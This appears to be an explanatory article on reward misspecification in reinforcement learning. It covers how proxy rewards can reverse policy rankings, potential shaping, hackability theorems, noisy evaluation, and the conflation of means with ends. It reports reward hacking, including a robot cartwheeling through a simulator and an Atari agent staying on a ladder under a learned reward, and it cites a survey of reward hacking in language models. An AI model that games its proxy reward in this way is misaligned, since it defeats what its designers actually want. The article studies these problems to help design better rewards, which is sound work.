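# Reward misspecification and unreliable policy rankings in reinforcement learning

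## How a reward function ranks policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The designer defines the score with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The reward function guides the agent during training, and people often use it afterwards to compare trained behaviours. Both uses depend on how the reward function ranks different behaviours, and a mistake in the function can change that ranking.

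### States, actions and expected return

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a Markov decision process by six parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them.

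A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The expected return J(π) is the average over all possible runs, and the policy ranking under R is the order of policies by J(π).

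How a reward function ranks policies also depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. The later reward is worth 0.70 now at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99, so waiting is better only at the higher discount factor. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) therefore attaches an ordering to each pair of reward function and discount factor. It gives the example of a driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and so ranks above the parked car. Few people would accept that order for a real car. The designer would have to lower the return for a crash to −90 just to rank the two equally.

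### The return as a weighted sum

A shopper can check a bill by adding the items in the order they crossed the till, or by multiplying each price by the quantity bought and adding the products. Expected return allows the same regrouping. The visit counts of a policy, F^π(s,a), record how often π takes action a in state s on average, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t of a visit. In symbols, F^π(s,a) is the expected value of Σ γ^t·1(s_t = s, a_t = a), with 1(·) equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. Each reward R(s,a) enters the return once per visit and with exactly that weight. Collecting the terms by state and action, instead of by time, gives

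J(π) = Σ R(s,a)·F^π(s,a),

where the sum covers every pair of state and action. (A reward that also depends on the next state fits the formula once one averages over the possible next states.) The rewards are the prices and the visit counts are the quantities.

Many authors call the visit counts the occupancy measure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses them to break J into two steps. The first maps a policy to its visit counts and does not involve the reward. The second maps the visit counts to a number and is linear in them. A mistake in the reward can enter only at the second step, where it changes what each visit is worth without changing how any policy behaves.

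Linearity also lets us picture the ranking geometrically. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a finite environment these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. With two states and two actions there are four coordinates, but the rules of the environment constrain them so that the points lie in a two-dimensional plane. A reward function defines a direction in this space, and a policy ranks higher the further it lies along that direction. Finding the best policy becomes a linear programming problem, and at least one corner is always a solution. A small change in the direction can reverse the ranking of policies that were nearly tied.

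For two policies, subtraction gives the comparison directly:

J(π) − J(π′) = Σ R(s,a)·[F^π(s,a) − F^π′(s,a)].

A reward function ranks two policies by the difference in their expected returns. This difference is a sum over situations, with each situation's reward multiplied by how much more often the first policy visits it than the second. The first policy ranks higher if the sum is positive and lower if it is negative. Situations that both policies visit equally often add nothing to the sum, even if the designer gave them badly wrong rewards. An error in the reward function reverses the ranking only if it changes the sign of the sum.

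### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, but designers usually cannot write it down. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Michael Littman and co-authors on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". Projects instead train or judge policies with a proxy reward, which someone wrote by hand or a program learned from data. Karwowski and colleagues recommend thinking of reward functions in practice as proxies for the objective rather than as its definition.

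Reward misspecification is a difference between proxy and true reward that can affect how policies are ordered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models, likewise defines it as a proxy's failure to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given output. A proxy that doubles every true reward has a large proxy gap but isn't misspecified, because the ranking stays the same.

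A ranking reversal occurs when one policy scores higher than another under the proxy reward but lower under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" when at least one pair of policies is reversed in this way. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, no two choices of rooms are reversed. Some choices tie under the proxy and differ under the true reward, but a tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

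Talk of a true reward assumes that some reward function captures the designer's wishes. Abel and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, which gives four deterministic policies. The designer considers three of them equally good and the fourth bad. Any reward that depends only on states and actions and makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. The designer can avoid this problem by accepting slightly different scores for the three good policies, but no reward of this form can express certain other orderings. The assumption is a reasonable working one, but when it fails, there is no true reward of this form against which to measure an error.

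Regret is the true return lost by using the chosen policy instead of the best available one, so it depends on which policies are available as well as on the reward.

### Two delivery robots

Robot A makes 10 deliveries a day and breaks 1 item. Robot B is more careful: it makes 8 deliveries and breaks 0.2 items a day, or one every five days. A delivery is worth 1 and a breakage costs w. Daily averages stand in for the discounted visit counts, and the scores are

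J(A) = 10 − w and J(B) = 8 − 0.2w.

A leads by 2 − 0.8w. The lead vanishes at w = 2.5, and beyond that point B ranks higher.

| Cost of a breakage, w | Robot A | Robot B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7.80 | A |
| 2.4 | 7.60 | 7.52 | A |
| 2.5 | 7.50 | 7.50 | tie |
| 2.6 | 7.40 | 7.48 | B |
| 10 | 0.00 | 6.00 | B |

Suppose the true cost is 2.6 and the designer writes 2.4. The error is under 8 per cent, but it reverses the ranking, so the designer picks A and earns 7.40 a day instead of 7.48, a loss of about 1 per cent. If the true cost is 2.4 and the designer writes 1, the error is seven times as large, but the ranking stays correct because both values are below 2.5, the cost at which the policies tie. The loss is large when the written cost is on the wrong side of the tie and the true cost is far from it. For example, if the designer writes 2.4 and the true cost is 10,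 A earns 6 a day less than B.

When two robots are nearly tied, a small error in the reward function can reverse their ranking, but choosing the worse one loses little. This applies when the robots are fixed and the designer already knows how they behave. When a training algorithm searches a huge set of policies for the highest-scoring one, a small error can lead to a large loss.

### Three questions about a ranking

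Saying that a reward function "ranks correctly" can mean that it ranks the better of two given policies higher, ranks the best available policy first, or puts all the policies in the right order. A firm deciding whether to replace its installed controller with a new one needs only a correct comparison of those two. A team training a policy from scratch needs the best policy to be ranked first.

A proxy that ranks all the policies correctly also settles the other two matters, but identifying the best policy guarantees little about how it ranks the rest. Suppose we add a third robot that never leaves its dock and scores 0 at every w. With a proxy cost of 5, B scores 7, A scores 5 and the docked robot scores 0. With the true cost of 12, B scores 5.6, A scores −2 and the docked robot scores 0. B comes first in both rankings, so choosing by the proxy gives zero regret. If B is under repair, though,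 a firm following the proxy would send out A, when it would do better to leave A in the warehouse.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make the same point about learned rewards in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second, the agent goes to A and appears to behave correctly. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Testing the trained agent only in its original environment cannot reveal this error.

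How a reward function ranks suboptimal policies also matters during training. Abel and colleagues consider a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands still. Muslimani and colleagues add that when an agent's actions have real consequences while it is still learning, people care about its performance over its whole lifetime, including under the intermediate policies it follows as it learns. Two reward functions with the same best policy can rank those intermediate policies differently.

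Checking a whole order takes much more work than checking a pair, since seven policies form 21 pairs and fifteen form 105.

### Noisy tests and failed training

A ranking can be wrong even when the reward is right, because in practice testers can only estimate J(π) by running the policy a number of times and averaging the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) treats the comparison of a new robot policy with an old one as a statistical test, which can wrongly find the new policy better or fail to detect a real improvement.

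Tests on robot hardware usually use 20 to 30 trials, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), few enough for a handful of lucky successes to reverse the ranking of two close policies. In a case discussed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two policies differ by 18 percentage points in success rate after 20 trials each, yet the chance that the policy with the lower score is really the better one exceeds one in ten. According to the same work, separating policies 20 points apart takes 57 matched pairs of trials.

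Larger samples do not always produce a complete ranking. Badithela and colleagues reanalysed seven policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced evaluation of robot policies on real hardware, using a method that limits the chance of even one wrong pairwise verdict to 10 per cent. After 5,106 evaluations, it placed the two weakest policies last and second to last but could not establish an order among the other five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.403 to 0.459. The RoboArena leaderboard's method ranked all seven at both 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations, but two neighbouring pairs swapped places between the two rankings, although the task and scoring had not changed.

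Ranking training algorithms is harder than ranking finished policies, because each trial trains a new policy and the results vary with randomness in both training and testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that researchers commonly used 3 to 10 training runs per task. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) reports that even 10,000 trials per algorithm and environment did not yield a unique ranking under its most conservative confidence intervals, and *Position* (2024) reports a similar result for very small environments. Comparing two finished policies usually takes far fewer runs.

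The two robots show that test noise, like a small error in w, mostly leads to the wrong choice when the regret is small. If deliveries never vary and breakages occur independently at the stated average rates, the daily difference in score at w = 2.4 averages 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. It would take 4,320 days of testing, nearly twelve years, for the average difference to reach two standard errors. At w = 10, two weeks are enough. More testing reduces the noise but doesn't correct w, so a firm that has chosen the wrong w would only get a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

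The remaining cause is a training algorithm that fails to optimise the reward it receives. Gleave and colleagues point out that the common check on a reward, training a policy on it and watching the result, cannot distinguish this failure from a bad reward. The failure is frequent. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the average performance of trained policies with the best experience the same agents generated during training, and found the best experience two to three times better. Part of this gap may be luck, since the best run will beat the average wherever outcomes vary, and Berseth defines the benchmark for a deterministic environment, in which the agent could replay its best sequence of actions. Still, the agents had found behaviour that their final policies did not reproduce.

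A bad reward can also go unnoticed when training is weak. Skalse and colleagues note that better optimisation often changes behaviour suddenly, and cite a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator. A proxy that looked harmless with one algorithm may produce quite different behaviour with a stronger one.

Scoring the disappointing policy under the proxy often shows which of the two faults is responsible. Suppose a designer trains with w = 2.6 and gets a robot that makes 7 deliveries and breaks 1 item a day. That robot scores 4.4, while robot B scores 7.48 under the same reward, so the training fell short and the result is not evidence against the reward. If the disappointing policy had instead scored above every known alternative, the designer would have reason to suspect w, and no amount of further training or testing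 under that w would correct it.

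## Which reward errors change the ranking

Before correcting a suspect reward function, a designer has to know which of its errors change the policy ranking. A numerically tiny error can reverse the ranking, even though other errors change every score without affecting it.

### Changes that keep the order

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number, so the order of the policies stays the same. For example, the owner of the two delivery robots can count rewards in euros or in cents without changing the ranking.

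Potential shaping alters the rewards more thoroughly. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If the potential rises steeply towards the customer's door, the robot gets a bonus for approaching the door and a penalty for turning back, which can help it learn. Over the first three steps of a run, the discounted additions are

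[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. With γ below 1 and a finite number of states, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total addition to the return is −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states.

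*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), each step adds exactly c. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step raises every return by 10, so the ranking stays the same, provided the bonus never stops. If it stops when the robot reaches its destination, a slow robot collects more of it than a fast one, and the ranking can change.

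A reward can also depend on which state an action happens to lead to. Suppose a robot throws a parcel towards a porch. The parcel lands on the porch with probability 0.8, for a reward of 1, and in the hedge with probability 0.2, for a reward of −1, so the expected reward is 0.6. A proxy that gives 0.5 for the porch and 1 for the hedge rewards the worse outcome more, but its expected reward is also 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so every policy keeps its expected return. This kind of change redistributes reward over an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. It includes any change to the reward for a transition that never occurs.

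In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Any other error in the reward function therefore changes the ranking of some policies.

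The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a linear function of its visit counts. If two such functions rank all policies the same way, they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Scaling removes the factor and shaping removes the constant, which leaves two rewards that give every policy the same return. A dimension count then shows that such rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution.

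With two states and two actions, for example, a reward function consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Redistribution can vary four of these independently and shaping another two. The remaining two define a direction and a length in the two-dimensional plane that holds the visit counts. Scaling changes only the length, so an error changes the ranking of all policies only if it changes the direction, which is a single angle.

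A proxy that ranks policies correctly under given dynamics and a given discount factor may rank them wrongly when either changes. Suppose that in the porch example the robot can also walk the parcel to the door, which earns 0.7 under both the true reward and the proxy, more than throwing earns under either. Then the owner fits a better arm, and 95 per cent of throws reach the porch. Throwing is now worth 0.9 under the true reward but only 0.525 under the proxy, which still ranks walking first.

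A change of discount factor can also change the ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that can reach its goal directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose a proxy adds 90 to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At γ = 0.99 they lower the return of the detour by 9, and large enough changes in the same ratio would outweigh the rest of the reward.

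A designer who only needs to identify the best policy can tolerate more reward errors than one who needs the full ranking. For example, lowering the reward for an action that no optimal policy would take keeps the optimal policies optimal but may change the order of the others.

The numerical size of a reward error is a poor guide to whether it changes the policy ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that multiplying a reward by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing the ranking. But a reward with very small values can be arbitrarily close to its own negative, which ranks the policies in the opposite order. A useful measure of distance between rewards therefore has to ignore changes that preserve the ranking.

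### The geometry of a reversal

For two policies π and π′, let d be the difference between their visit counts, F^π − F^π′. The weighted sum that compares their expected returns is the dot product of the reward with d. It is zero for every reward on the plane through the origin perpendicular to d (a hyperplane if there are more than three coordinates). Rewards on one side of the plane rank π higher, and those on the other side rank π′ higher. A proxy therefore reverses the pair exactly when it lies on the opposite side of the plane from the true reward.

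For the two delivery robots, d is (2, 0.8) and the reward is (1, −w). These vectors are perpendicular when w = 2.5, so the robots tie at that breakage penalty.

For each pair of policies, the rewards that score both equally form a plane. Together these planes divide the space of rewards into wedges, and all the rewards inside a wedge rank the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states in which each action takes the agent to a state of its choice. Its four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict orders, but a reward function can produce only 12 of them. Four policies form six pairs, and the visit counts lie in a two-dimensional plane, where the six boundaries are different lines through the origin and so make 12 wedges.

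### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues show how easily a sensible simplification fails, using the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. This gives eight policies. Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.5, 2], and the designer uses the proxy [1, 1, 1].

The proxy only counts rooms, so it can reverse the true ranking only if some set of rooms is truly worth more than a larger set. The most valuable single room is worth 2, less than the least valuable pair at 2.5. The most valuable pair is worth 3.5, less than all three rooms at 4.5. A larger set is always worth more, so the proxy reverses nothing, and the two rewards are "unhackable".

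If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3]. The kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which total 2.5, but the proxy gives the kitchen 1 and the pair 2. The unchanged proxy still gives every room a positive value, but it becomes hackable once the kitchen's true value exceeds 2.5.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True [1, 1.5, 2] | True [1, 1.5, 3] |
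|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Cleaning all three rooms ranks first in every column, so a robot with enough time and battery would clean the whole house under this proxy and lose no true reward. The reversal lowers its true reward, by 0.5, only when it has to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms.

With the first set of values, the proxy is also what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification of the true reward. A simplification can turn a strict preference into a tie, but it cannot reverse a preference or break an existing tie. Here the proxy makes the three single rooms tie with each other, and the three pairs tie with each other. Some unhackable proxies are not simplifications. If the three rooms are equally valuable, the proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable, but it breaks the tie between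 the kitchen and the attic.

As a rule of thumb, the designer can omit rooms if together they are worth no more than the least valuable remaining room. Skalse and colleagues found no comparably simple rule for proxies in general. The designer has to check that no two sets of rooms swap places in the ranking, and a building with 20 rooms has more than a million sets.

### Policies that use chance

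The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random what to clean. If the true values are again [1, 1.5, 2], and the robot cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing, its average score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 under the proxy and 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 under the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

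This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same expected return. Constant rewards are trivial, even after shaping or redistribution. The theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies in any finite environment. If the proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial, the proxy either ranks these policies exactly as the true reward does or reverses at least one pair. Its errors cannot consist only of ties between policies that the true reward ranks differently.

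The coin toss also gives the easiest proof. Suppose a proxy reverses no pair. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two tosses a weighted coin once, at the start of the run, then follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily. Any other policy π ties with the mixture at some λ = α under the true reward and at some λ = β under the proxy. If α and β differ, every mixture between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, which is a reversal. So α and β must be equal, which means both rewards place every policy at the same point on the scale from worst to best, and the two rankings agree. In the cleaning example, the kitchen is at 2/4.5 = 0.44 on the true scale and at 1/3 on the proxy scale, and the gamble at 0.4 falls between them.

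In environments with many steps, this proof needs policies that remember the coin toss, because an agent in a hallway that tosses once and keeps walking left or right behaves differently from one that tosses again at every step. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues use the geometry of the visit counts. The policies that give every action some probability fill a solid region with no gaps. Each point in this region lies on two surfaces, one where the true return is constant and one where the proxy return is constant. Both surfaces are flat because both returns are linear in the visit counts. If the surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher than at the original point and the true return is lower. Since the region is solid, some point in the wedge belongs to a real policy, and the proxy reverses the order of that policy and the original one.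 The surfaces can avoid crossing only if they coincide. In that case the two rewards rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders reverse every pair of policies with unequal returns.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* reaches the same result without assuming linearity in the reward. If a small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the two returns rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If no policy allows such a change, the rankings agree everywhere. The argument also applies to errors in a world model, an agent's internal model of how the environment responds to its actions. An agent with a perfect reward but a slightly wrong world model can therefore also rank policies in the wrong order.

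The theorem still holds if we ignore poor policies, which a competent training algorithm would never produce, or very random ones. The proof needs only a small solid region of visit counts, and one exists both among policies within any fixed margin of the best return and among policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

### Why a finite set of policies is different

A finite set of policies is a set of separate points, and none of them may lie in the wedge between the two surfaces. This is why the proxy [1, 1, 1] does not reverse the ranking of any two of the eight deterministic cleaning policies. In any finite environment, the deterministic policies without memory form a finite set.

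Skalse and colleagues show how to construct an unhackable proxy for such a set by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which would eventually reverse every preference between policies. Because returns vary continuously with the reward, two policies must tie before their order reverses. The proxy is the reward at the first such tie. It gives equal returns to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no preferences.

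The construction has to avoid passing through a trivial reward, which ties all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this is impossible when the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, a case the original theorem had overlooked. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that ties them is trivial, so any non-trivial proxy ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order. The corrected theorem excludes such sets of policies.

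In the two-state environment, each of the twelve policy orders occupies a wedge with two edges, and on each edge one pair of policies ties. Every order therefore has only two non-trivial simplifications. A designer cannot make a different pair tie without reversing another comparison or making all four policies tie.

If no two policies in a fixed, finite list of candidates tie under the true reward, that reward lies strictly inside its wedge of rewards that give the same ranking, and a sufficiently small error in any direction leaves the order unchanged. A firm comparing five finished controllers, with no ties among them, can therefore tolerate some error in the reward. How much depends on the pair that the smallest error would reorder, and adding candidates can reduce this margin but never increase it. The theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the one the designer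 wrote is safe.

### High correlation still allows reversals

People often defend a proxy by showing that its scores correlate strongly with the true ones. Suppose the true and proxy returns across a collection of policies are jointly normal with correlation ρ. For two policies picked at random, the difference in true return and the difference in proxy return are also jointly normal with correlation ρ, and both have mean zero. The proxy ranks the pair in the wrong order when these differences have opposite signs.

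The probability of this follows from another picture with wedges. Draw two fixed directions in a plane, separated by an angle θ whose cosine is ρ, and a random arrow that is equally likely to point anywhere. The arrow's lengths along the two directions behave like the two differences, apart from their scale. They have opposite signs when the arrow falls into either of two wedges, each of width θ, out of a full circle of 2π. The probability of a reversal is therefore 2θ/2π, or

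arccos(ρ)/π.

At a correlation of 0.89, the angle is about 27 degrees, and the proxy reverses the order of about 15 per cent of random pairs. Among 20 policies, which form 190 pairs, that is about 29 reversals.

| Correlation | Angle | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.89 | 27° | 15% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% |

Most of the reversed pairs have similar true returns. At a correlation of 0.89, the proxy reverses 45 per cent of pairs whose true returns differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, 8 per cent of pairs one standard deviation apart, and 0.3 per cent of pairs two standard deviations apart. This proxy may be adequate for a user who only wants to tell good policies from terrible ones.

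These figures describe pairs drawn at random. A training algorithm selects for policies with unusually high proxy scores, and the correlation measured across ordinary policies may not hold among those.

### Do trivial reversals count?

The theorem about stochastic policies does not distinguish between a reversal that loses a thousandth of a point and one that destroys the robot. It is also symmetric between proxy and true reward, so it counts cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They worry more about simple policies with a high true return and a low proxy return. Training may find these early, while both scores are still rising, and the designer comes to trust the proxy before the true return starts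 to fall.

The theorem proves that reversals exist, but not that they cause large losses or that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that designers should restrict the available policies or limit how hard they optimise, and should check a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. The theorem supports this as a precaution because it rules out a general proof of safety based on the ranking alone, though the urgency depends on the size of the losses.

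Several proposed definitions of reward hacking ignore harmless cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* uses one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy. The cleaning robot's proxy passes this test even when the kitchen is worth 3, because maximising it still means cleaning the whole house. However, the test covers only the policy that maximises the proxy, and a training run that stops early may end at a different one.

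Another option is to set a threshold ε and ignore smaller reversals. Skalse and colleagues suggest applying it to the difference in true return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies it to both sides when comparing world models, so a reversal counts only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε under each model. When applied to rewards, the two versions can give very different results. With a written breakage cost of 2.4, a true cost of 10 and ε at 0.1, delivery robot A comes out ahead by only 0.08 under the proxy. The two-sided version therefore ignores the reversal, even though choosing A lowers the true return by 6 a day.

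## How small errors can lead to large losses

When a proxy reverses the order of two policies, the resulting loss depends on the difference between their true returns. A bound on the reward error at each step also bounds this loss, but in some environments the bound on the loss is larger than the difference in true return between the best and worst policies.

### An upper limit on the loss

Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most δ at every step. With discounting, the errors in any policy's return add up to at most

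δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

Write Ĵ for the expected return under the proxy, and suppose the proxy ranks π at least as high as π′ although π′ is truly better. The proxy overrates π by at most δ/(1 − γ) and underrates π′ by at most the same amount, so

J(π′) − J(π) ≤ [Ĵ(π′) + δ/(1 − γ)] − [Ĵ(π) − δ/(1 − γ)] ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ).

The last step holds because Ĵ(π) ≥ Ĵ(π′). If π is the best policy under the proxy and π′ is the best under the true reward, the same inequality bounds the regret of π.

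With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a return can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and a reward error of 0.01 per step can lower it by at most 2. That is small compared with 100, but an agent earns 100 only if it receives the highest reward at every step, which few environments allow. If the agent can collect a reward of 1 only once in a hundred steps and gets 0 otherwise, even the best policy earns at most about 1.6. No policy can then lose more than about 1.6, so a limit of 2 doesn't rule out any loss.

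### A mistake at an intermediate step

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a small environment in which the agent loses everything it could have gained. The environment has a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1 and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent can stay or move in the first two states. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε; otherwise the agent stays there. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state.

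Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step over a very long run. By this measure, the loss is at most 2δ.

If ε = 1/100 and M = 100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the common state averages 0 per step, and one that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, the lowest possible average.

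Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of x and gets everything else right. Under the proxy, always moving earns (x + 100)/102 per step, and staying in the intermediate state earns x. Staying therefore earns more if x is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With x = 1, the agent moves to the intermediate state and stays there, earning 1 per step under the proxy and −1 under the true reward.

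For other values of ε and M, staying wins when x exceeds εM/(1 + ε). The rarer and more valuable the goal, the smaller the error needed, as a share of the range of rewards:

| ε | M | Best true average | Staying wins above | Error needed, as share of reward range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 1/1000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

In the middle row, the agent loses 1.97 per step. This is about 2 per cent of the range of rewards, but it is the full difference between the best and worst policies. It is also close to the theoretical limit of 2, which holds because subtracting 1 from the proxy in every state brings it within 1 of the true reward everywhere without changing the policy ranking.

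### Confusing means with ends

A designer might well reward the intermediate state, because the agent has to pass through it. Marklund and colleagues describe this as confusing a state's reward with its value. A state's value is the total reward an agent can expect to collect from there onwards if it follows the best policy. In the example with M = 100, the intermediate state has the lowest reward but nearly the highest value. Its value is 97.1 higher than the common state's, and the goal's is 99.0 higher.

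They say that a proxy conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

In the example, a β of just over 2 per cent is enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state. The first theorem shows more generally that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter than necessary. For a β of 2.1 per cent, they would require M to exceed 20,000, although 100 is enough.

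An agent that stays put can collect a conflated reward indefinitely, because it receives the reward again at every step. Potential shaping based on the same values would not trap the agent, because it adds no reward for staying put.

A reward learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that attributes the choice to taste will cook more vegetables instead of looking for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares two short pieces of behaviour by the rewards along the way plus the value of the final state. The standard learning method assumes that people consider only the rewards.

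When the person compares two single steps from the same starting state, the starting reward is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The learning method attributes the choice to the rewards of those states, so it learns their values as rewards. By the second theorem, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1.

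A third theorem applies this result to the three-state environment. The learned reward traps the agent in the intermediate state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100, this threshold is about 1.01. The goal is worth reaching only if M exceeds 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the agent should go there. More data would not help, because the theorem assumes an unlimited amount.

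The theorems about severe losses cover only this environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real ones. They argue that severe losses are a danger wherever the agent can return to a rewarding state only rarely but can easily stay in an unrewarding state that leads to it. They cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder and take a key to finish the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

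### Sudden changes in the best policy

In the three-state environment with M = 100, raising x from 0.98 to 1.00 makes staying in the intermediate state the best policy under the proxy, instead of always moving. The best proxy average rises only from 0.99 to 1.00, but the true average of the chosen policy falls from 0.97 to −1.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) distinguishes the effect of a reward change on the best achievable value from its effect on the best policy. If no reward changes by more than Δ, the best value achievable from any state under the new reward differs from the old best value by at most Δ/(1 − γ). The best policy has no such guarantee, because when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best action. A policy that always picks the best action can then switch abruptly.

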